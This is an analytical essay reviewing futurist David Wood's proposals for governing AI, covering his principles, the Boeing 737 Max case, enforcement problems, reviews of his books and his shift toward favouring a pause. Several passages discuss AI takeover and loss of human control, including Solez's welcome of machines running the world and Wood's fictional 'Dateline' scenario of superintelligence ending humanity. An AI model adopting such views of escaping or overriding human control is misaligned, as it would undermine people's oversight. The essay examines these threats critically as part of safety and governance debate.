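Wood would allow some technologies that science can't explain. Bayer introduced aspirin in 1897, and nobody knew how it worked until 1971. He compares many deep neural networks to aspirin, because they often give good results but nobody can say why, or where they will stop working. He would tolerate such a system for a while if people can catch its failures and repair them in time. If a failure could escalate beyond repair, he would require developers to first make the system explainable, and the explanation would have to match what happens inside it.

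The aspirin comparison slightly favors AI, because doctors had decades of experience with aspirin, which partly made up for not understanding it, but a new AI model has no such record. Wood's rule is also stricter than it looks. Even Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable, so anyone who followed the rule would not use today's largest models for any task where a failure could be irreversible.

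### Responsible development

Five more principles, in Transpolitica's *Responsible development*, concern how companies behave:

- *Insist on accountability*: end licence terms that disclaim all responsibility, and make it legally costly to cut corners on safety.
- *Penalise disinformation*: punish companies that knowingly or recklessly mislead people about a product, in proportion to the damage that could follow.
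- *Design for cooperation*: work together on safety, with public money for open standards and preferential terms for open-source algorithms.
- *Analyse via simulations*: put products under stress in virtual environments before release.
- *Maintain human oversight*: have people review and approve what automated systems propose.

Wood expects AI to do more and more of the designing, testing and monitoring of new technology. He would let several independent AIs check a proposal, but a team of people would make the final decision in any serious or contentious matter. These people would need regular practice at deciding without AI, for example in role-playing exercises that simulate a fast-moving crisis.

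Wood's stated reason for human control is that AI systems are "for the time being" limited in their general understanding. But that reason would no longer apply once AGI arrived, which is when he thinks the danger is greatest. He would then have to justify human control by his other worry, that an AGI might have the wrong values.

Another difficulty is that some decisions need a faster response than people can give, as Wood (2022) accepts in *Rethinking*, a post from that December. He considers letting narrow AIs act directly while more general ones only give advice. This might limit the damage from either kind, but he admits that competition would push companies to make the narrow systems cleverer.

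### Evolution and enforcement

Wood thinks the last four principles may be the most important, because without them the others could remain wishful thinking. He explains them in Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*:

- *Build consensus regarding principles*: discuss the list widely, and revise it if the discussion shows a need.
- *Provide incentives to address omissions*: supply money, training or staff where developers fall short.
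- *Halt development if principles are not upheld*: stop work if developers can't meet a principle and something blocks the remedy.
- *Consolidate progress via legal frameworks*: write parts of the list into law, with penalties.

Wood expects the halting rule to shock some readers, and cites Toyota, where any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line. This slowed production at first, but it exposed faults quickly and made the cars better. Toyota benefited from its own caution by selling those better cars, whereas an AI company that stops work may mostly protect strangers while its rivals take its customers. Wood recognises this problem, which is why he wants laws as well as good management.

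Wood cites American history as evidence that laws can restrain powerful companies. From the 1890s, antitrust laws reduced the power of large companies in railways, steel, tobacco and oil, and other laws restricted unsafe food and fake medicines. He wants AI laws to be strong but quick to change when public review shows a mistake. He also insists on *democratic* politics, because politicians with too much power can be as harmful as companies that have too much.

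### Why a technical fix is not enough

In *Vital Foresight*, the section on the principles comes just before one that Wood titled "Two non-solutions". His endnotes, on the Transpolitica site, don't identify the two. They may be among the four ideas he rejects in Transpolitica's *No easy solutions*, a chapter of the 2022 book:

- *The free market*: buyers will supposedly reject robots that harm people. But a robot with a perfect record can fail in new circumstances, and a less reliable one may sell because it is cheaper.
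- *Cosmic destiny*: humanity has survived so far, perhaps with help from God or Gaia. But past catastrophes were local, and more powerful technology could cause a global one.
- *A colony on Mars*: a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity could probably reach Mars too.
- *Merging with AI*: the brain would be a bottleneck. In Wood's made-up figures, AI might become a thousand times smarter while people linked to it became only ten times smarter. A superintelligent person could also be as dangerous as a superintelligent machine.

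Wood is nearly as doubtful about purely technical answers. In a November 2022 post, he imagines two brilliant researchers, Mary and Flo, who find a way to ensure their AI never harms humanity. Their method would not stop other people from releasing an unsafe AI first. A full solution therefore also needs suitable organisations, economic incentives, laws and political oversight.

That is a good argument that technical work is insufficient, but Wood goes further and calls the search for a technical fix "arguably, a distraction". This is hard to reconcile with his own list, because developers can't reject opacity or verify an advanced AI without technical methods that don't exist yet. In a later chapter of the same book, on the Transpolitica site, he even proposes that the law should require as much effort on AI safety as on AI capabilities. His argument is stronger in his December post, where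 he separates controlling an AGI, which may be impossible, from controlling the companies that might build one. He intends the principles mainly for the companies.

### The Boeing 737 Max

In *Dateline*, his 2024 scenario of failed AI governance, Wood uses two crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft as a warning about software that people can't control. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

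By Wood's account, Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, wanted a new aircraft quickly, so it put larger engines on its old 737 design. This could make the plane unstable in rare situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was about to stall. Engineers warned that a faulty sensor could trigger it at the wrong time. Pilots could switch MCAS off if they acted fast enough, but Boeing skipped retraining them, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane.

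The US House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020), supports this outline and adds damning details. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots that the system existed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

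Wood doesn't match these failures to his principles in *Dateline*, so the pairings here are not his:

| Failure | Relevant principle | What Boeing or the FAA could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing hurried to adapt an old design | Question desirability | Compared it with other ways to compete |
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Promote resilience | Compared two sensors and shut MCAS off if they disagreed |
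| The specification did not deal safely with a false reading | Promote verifiability | Checked the specification as well as the code |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Clarify risks to users | Described it in the manual and trained them |
| Managers overruled engineers | Require peer reviews | Sent the objections to outside reviewers |
| Pilots had only seconds to regain control | Maintain human oversight | Limited how often and how far MCAS could move the nose |
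| The planes flew on after the first crash | Halt development | Grounded the fleet in 2018 |

Verifiability is the most instructive of these. The problem with MCAS was a gap in its specification. The software did roughly what Boeing had designed it to do, so checking only for programming errors would have found little wrong.

The case matches Wood's principles suspiciously well, as almost any disaster would once investigators had found the causes. For instance, simulation, which is on Wood's list, did reveal the danger, but Boeing built the aircraft anyway. Aviation also had strict laws and a specialised regulator. The case therefore supports Wood's emphasis on enforcement, but it also shows that a law's effectiveness depends on the people who apply it.

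The grounding of the 737 Max is more encouraging. Countries around the world stopped it from flying within days of the second crash, despite the cost to Boeing. This worked because aircraft are easy to find and each country controls its own airspace, whereas an AI model is much easier to copy and hide.

### Can anyone enforce the principles?

A company loses little by halting if all its rivals halt too, but it may be ruined if they don't. In Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, Wood argues that people will accept restrictions more readily once they see that cheats gain nothing. This would require what he calls "trustable monitoring", surveillance broad enough to catch violations but run in a way the public can trust. It would also require public funding, so that inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect.

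Wood would start with a small group of countries, such as the G7, and expand. Members would impose economic sanctions on countries whose projects broke the rules. He prefers this to banning AGI, partly because countries would find it easier to accept and partly because nobody knows which improvements to today's AI might lead to AGI. But the plan has to work while some countries are still outside the group, and if one of them were close to AGI, it might well decide that getting there was worth the sanctions.

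Wood also recognises, in Transpolitica's *Growing a coalition of the willing*, that everyone may wait for someone else to lead. He proposes to keep issuing calls to action, starting with a request that readers recommend his book, but this is unlikely to be enough.

Wood (2025) gives a better reply in the later *An audacious singularity analogy*, which compares safer AI to clean energy. People resisted giving up dirty fuels while the alternatives cost more, but they will switch willingly once clean energy is cheaper. Likewise, AI without its own desires or autonomy might provide the cures and other benefits people want from AGI, and companies would then have less reason to race. This would make enforcement much easier, but only if the safer systems can compete. Wood warns that the analogy is somewhat too simple and that powerful interests would still resist.

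Even willing companies would have trouble knowing when to stop. Wood would halt work when developers can't follow a principle "adequately", but he gives no number for how much opacity or risk is too much. In a June 2023 post, he partly fills the gap by distinguishing between "harm", which is local and which people can learn from, and "ruin", which is global. He would have regulators allow some trial and error when the risk is harm, but not when it is ruin. The distinction is sensible, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a one in a thousand chance of ruin is acceptable. A number wouldn't settle everything either, since the FAA had an estimate of future crashes and still let the planes fly.

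The principles can also conflict. Wood wants to encourage open-source algorithms for the sake of cooperation, but once a company has published a powerful system, nobody can reliably halt its use. Monitoring every laboratory for violations may mean intrusive surveillance of the people who work there. The principle "Clarify trade-offs" would make such conflicts explicit but not resolve them.

Wood leaves that to public debate. Calum Chace, his co-host on the London Futurists podcast, doubted that people could settle their moral disagreements before AGI arrives. Wood answered that they could go step by step, starting with narrower questions such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons. He cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as proof that broad agreement is possible. Chace objected that countries often ignore it.

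### The halting rule and the proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed measures similar to parts of Wood's list in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Wood, Amodei opposes a general pause.

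Wood's and Amodei's halts differ mainly in what starts and ends them. Wood's begins when developers fail to meet a principle and lasts until they meet it. Amodei's waiting period would begin with a jump in capability, even if nobody had done anything wrong, and would end after a set time. A fixed wait is easier to enforce, because counting days is easier than judging whether a system is too opaque. But 90 days may pass without anyone understanding the new model, and then only the government's power to block training would keep the halt in place, as Wood's rule would. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

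Wood expected companies to resist such limits, and he was only partly right. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Wood's demand for independent, publicly funded inspectors is a reasonable response to that suspicion.

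International law lags further behind. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call belongs under Wood's heading of consensus, not law. It fits his plan to start with a few countries and expand, but he had in mind the G7, which includes the United States. Neither the United States nor China signed, and six countries could hardly force either to halt.

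## How the book was received and what Wood has argued since

### Endorsements and interviews

Wood collected ten endorsements for *Vital Foresight*. José Cordeiro, vice chair of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, calls the book Wood's masterpiece. Gordon Silverman, a retired professor of electrical and computer engineering, thinks it gives readers a coherent way to approach problems that humanity must solve to survive. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, praises its practical advice.

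Authors choose their endorsements, so these are better evidence of who liked the book than of how good it is. Some of the ten endorsers have also worked closely with Wood. Chace co-hosts the London Futurists podcast with him, and Cordeiro co-wrote *The Death of Death* with him. None of the endorsements mentions AI, even though Wood calls the chapter on the Singularity the culmination of the book.

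Another endorser, the futurist Steve Wells, interviewed Wood when the book came out. According to Informing Choices' *The Future of Active Transhumanism*, they discussed what separates good foresight from bad, and how to steer towards superabundance. The interviews about the 2022 successor seem to have been just as friendly. In *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*, Danaylov (2022) introduced his third conversation with Wood by calling the framework unique and Wood "singularly qualified" to write it. They talked for two hours, partly about why Wood sees it as insufficient to follow the "proactionary principle", which favours freedom to innovate over precaution.

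Singularity, the organisation behind Singularity University, also had Wood on its podcast to discuss whether people should merge with AI, although Wood has criticised how Singularity University uses the word "singularity". The published notes for all three interviews list topics but no objections.

### Solez's review

Kim Solez, a professor of pathology at the University of Alberta, endorsed the book and then reviewed it for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. In *Vitality of Intelligence in New Book on Active Transhumanism* (2022), Solez calls it the most practically useful book about the future he has ever read. He enjoyed it from beginning to end, especially the wartime and governmental scenarios, and liked its empathetic tone. He declared no conflict of interest and did not mention his endorsement.

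Most of the review is about Solez's own ideas, which he says he combined with Wood's because he thinks readers will benefit. Wood's book has no pictures inside, so Solez supplies ten by his own collaborators because he believes images can express things that words can't. He also describes how he and one collaborator, Ishita Moghe, complained about statements by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and about a Finnish online course on AI, and suggests they got both changed. He discusses *Vital Foresight* mainly in the introduction and conclusion, and doesn't examine its arguments in detail in either.

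One passage could have led to a test of Wood's method. For ten years Solez had been preparing transplant pathologists for the first complex organ grown from stem cells. That still seemed a long way off in October 2021, when he saw the first transplant of a pig kidney into a person. Solez concludes that the timing of such advances is hard to predict. A more useful lesson, based on Wood's method, would be to plan for several rival technologies and choose in advance the signs that would show which one was ahead.

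Solez's main suggestion is to add a chapter about a world with far more intelligence than today's, either because machines have become conscious or because people have brain implants. He thinks people in such a world should make becoming kinder a primary goal. He expects that machines will eventually run the world and have to decide whether to accommodate humans or ignore them, and that proof of our "basic goodness" would ensure that they accommodate us.

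### Who should be in charge?

This puts Solez at odds with Stuart Russell. Wood had promoted Russell's 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. Russell holds that people must stay in control of machines, even machines much smarter than they are. Solez calls this "human chauvinism" and complains that Russell does not justify it. Solez would welcome machines being in charge. In his utopia, people wake up to find that pollution has gone, and machines stop any fight as soon as it starts.

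Solez has a better objection to Russell's idea that machines should learn what each person wants. Eight billion people want many incompatible things, and Solez says Russell offers no fair way to choose between them. This is a serious problem, but Solez's utopia has it too, because a machine that stops a fight over land must still decide who gets the land.

Solez's hope also depends on what the machines value. Proof of human goodness would sway only a machine that already cared about goodness, and such a machine might well treat people decently without proof. He concedes that the evidence for our goodness is currently weak. He proposes building a similar goodness into machines, which would help a great deal, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

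Wood doubts that greater intelligence brings kindness. In his 2024 scenario *Dateline*, he points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed at least 13 people. The cult had recruited so many graduates of top universities that it became known as "the religion for the elite". Wood thinks this should have been enough to challenge the idea that cleverer people are always kinder, and so the hope that a superintelligence is bound to be benevolent.

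One cult is enough to disprove the claim that intelligence always brings kindness, but not to show that the two are unrelated. Even if greater intelligence usually brings kindness, that would be little comfort if a single exception could end human control. Solez accepts that becoming smarter would not necessarily make people kinder, so he has reason to share Wood's worry about machines.

Wood partly answers the charge of chauvinism in another post on his blog. He thinks people could choose to create new sentient minds after weighing the pros and cons, but he does not think this is more important than keeping humanity safe from flawed AI. He can therefore defend human control without claiming that only human minds matter.

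Russell's position also raises the question of which humans would be in control. Wood (2025), in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, argues that the few owners of near-AGI systems could be as dangerous as the systems. Once AGI does almost every job better than people, most people will have no economic value and will depend on the owners' goodwill. The owners could afford to share, but they might fear attack by one another, especially if the next advance would briefly put one of them ahead. Wood expects them to prioritize their own security and perhaps strike first. He expects rival superintelligences to behave the same way for the same reason.

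This argument is stronger than the one from Aum Shinrikyo because it doesn't require anyone to be wicked. It explains why owners would put their own safety first, but less well why they would refuse to share when they would lose almost nothing by sharing. But Wood's conclusion doesn't depend on explaining that refusal. He wants society to act well before AGI arrives, while it still has some power over the owners.

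### From ostriches to Bletchley Park

Wood's view of AI systems has changed as they have improved. In 2022 he wrote that GPT-3 had no genuine understanding. By September 2026 he was "baffled and astonished" by people who insisted that AIs understand nothing, and he posted ChatGPT's reply to them with approval. The next month, in *AGI and Social Coherence* (Wood, 2026), he invited readers to join a survey on how AGI could strengthen society by 2035. He also shared slides that summarised the answers of ten AI models.

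Wood has also changed how he warns people. In a February 2023 post, he complained about "AGI ostriches", people who dismissed the danger without listening, but he put much of the blame on those trying to warn them. He wanted to retire the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment he had cited in *Vital Foresight*, because he thought the public needed plainer examples, such as malware that escapes its makers' control or an AI-run climate intervention that goes wrong.

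In November 2023, Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Two months earlier, in *Bletchley Park*, Wood (2023) listed seven ways the summit could fail. Delegates might talk only about today's AI, tell happy stories about innovation, or compete to make pious statements about fairness. They might also underrate the benefits of advanced AI, trust companies to monitor themselves, involve too few countries, or forget how much governments can achieve.

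The first of these marks a change from 2021. *Vital Foresight* had discussed infotech hazards mainly through existing problems such as cyberattacks, but Wood now feared that existing problems would crowd out discussion of future ones. He was right that a summit has limited time. But a biased system is also evidence that developers can't yet make AI do what they intend, so existing and future problems overlap more than he allows.

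In April 2025, Wood judged the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul a decent start. He thought the third summit, in Paris that February, had succumbed to virtue signalling and a poor understanding of the risks, so his list of failures fitted Paris better than the summit he wrote it for.

### A history of the end of humanity

*Dateline* is Wood's fullest attempt at the plainer examples he had called for. In it, an isolated AI, running out of power on 1 January 2036, looks back on how humanity ended. Wood hopes the scenario will be "self-unfulfilling" because readers will act to prevent it.

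Alongside WannaCry and the Boeing 737 Max, Wood draws a warning from what Aum Shinrikyo failed to do. The cult had gathered worse weapons than the one it used, but it lacked the skill to cause mass destruction with them. He sums up the danger in an equation:

*Adverse motivation + Technology + Knowledge + Vulnerability = Catastrophe*

Wood argues that AI could give a future group more technology and knowledge. The plus signs are misleading, though, because in a sum, plenty of one ingredient can make up for the lack of another, whereas the cult failed because one was missing. Multiplication fits better. Let *m* be the chance that a group has the motive, *t* the chance that it then has the technology, *k* the chance that it also has the knowledge, and *v* the chance that its target is vulnerable. The risk is then *m* × *t* × *k* × *v*. If AI doubles *t* and *k*, the risk quadruples, even if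 nobody becomes more hostile. If better defences also halve *v*, the risk only doubles. This version shows more clearly than Wood's why defences are worth having even when nobody can remove the motive.

Another real case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected combatants in Gaza. Wood acknowledges disputes about how it worked. By his account, it sometimes picked out the wrong person because a phone had passed to a relative, and its overseers gave it more autonomy as the conflict intensified. He concludes that people find it easy to promise in calm times not to connect powerful weapons to unreliable software, but much harder to keep that promise in a war. This is a problem for his principle of human oversight, since the overseers may relax it themselves.

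The later warnings are fictional. AI-made fakes help ruthless politicians win elections. In 2028, after journalists refuse to believe whistleblowers, a group that hates technology uses an AI to help create a virus that kills nearly a billion people. A religion built around an AI then almost starts a nuclear war.

Governments fail to respond, partly because of "accelerationists", who want superintelligence as soon as possible. The accelerationists pretend to share the public's concerns about bias and jobs in order to push safety rules aside. A coalition of safety advocates wins some pledges, including one to work on remote shutdown mechanisms, but secretive developers outside it have far more money and reach superintelligence first.

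Wood is persuasive about how institutions explain warnings away. The plot is less persuasive, because a long chain of events is less likely than any single event in it. It also relies on accelerationists who lie about their aims, whereas his later argument about oligarchs doesn't require villains. Wood offers only a disaster here, while the Mont Fleur team included a hopeful future alongside three bad ones.

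### The book Wood called dangerous

In July 2025, Wood reviewed Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* under the title "The most dangerous book about AI ever written". He agrees with Becker that technology billionaires overrate their own abilities, underestimate the difficulty of settling other planets, and disregard their critics. But he thinks Becker uses the billionaires' faults to dismiss the danger of superintelligence.

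Wood says Becker assumes that superintelligence would require a detailed copy of the human brain. He replies that developers now "grow" AI through training and don't need to understand the brain first. Becker also argues that exponential trends such as Moore's law come to an end. Wood answers that progress can be uneven as long as it reaches the point where AI can improve the design of further AI. He imagines a chimpanzee reassuring the others that humans are no threat because no single number measures human superiority.

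These are good replies to the arguments as Wood describes them. But he quotes very little of Becker's book, so readers of the review can't easily tell whether his descriptions are fair. His evidence that the book has misled many people is also thin. He cites its average of 4.29 stars from 466 ratings on Goodreads.

To explain why such books find readers, Wood returns to the "singularity shadow" from *Vital Foresight*. He argues that critics who notice the enthusiasts' careless claims go on to reject the whole subject. He concludes, "I need to up my game," after years of trying to improve the discussion.

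### From governing AGI to pausing it

Wood has changed his position most on whether anyone should build AGI yet. In 2022 he preferred rules backed by sanctions to a ban. Just after Donald Trump's election victory, Wood (2024) argued in *A bump on the road* that leaders should restrain superintelligence and rely on "utility AI", which lacks general intelligence but could still provide the benefits they want. He had earlier proposed that an agreement start with a group such as the G7, but he now wanted it to start with the United States and China.

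In August 2025, Wood wrote that his views had evolved since he began working on AGI with the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists. His top priority had shifted from governing AGI as it arrived to pausing any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the world could be highly confident that the result would be beneficial.

Wood put the chance of a pause at about two in three, while one online commenter put it at one in a hundred. Wood replied that no organisation is ungovernable given enough public or political will, but he takes for granted the political will that his critics doubt. He also argued that small laboratories probably lack the computing power to make the breakthrough first, and he cited nuclear winter again, though Gorbachev had other reasons to end the arms race. By December 2026 no general pause was in place, and Dario Amodei still opposed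 one.

Wood's 2021 thesis had a gap, since it allowed only for destruction or superabundance. He has now filled it by estimating a one-in-twelve chance that the world will be relatively unchanged in 2045.

A reader, Bill Trowbridge, asked how to tell better AI from AGI, and suggested that developers would keep improving AI until it became AGI. Wood answered that the distinction is worth drawing even if it is difficult, and pointed to proposals by the campaign group ControlAI. But in *Dateline* he had criticised people who drew a sharp line between narrow and general AI, because even narrow systems vary in how general they are. Both the pause and "utility AI" need such a line, and in November 2025 he admitted that the line was hard to identify.

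In February 2026 Wood proposed funding experiments on middle-aged mice to make a pause more acceptable. Some people want superintelligence quickly because they expect it to cure ageing, and they accept a risk of disaster because death from ageing otherwise seems certain. Wood argues that these people would feel less need to rush if existing methods could greatly extend the lives of mice. The experiments aim to at least double the remaining lifespan of 18-month-old mice, from about 12 months to 24. An earlier trial of four treatments fell short, and the new one will combine eight.

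Wood discloses that he is the part-time executive director of the charity that would receive the money. He also accepts that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries drive the race. His timetable may be the larger problem, because he expects success with mice by the end of 2030, and several of the forecasts made in 2026 put AGI before then.
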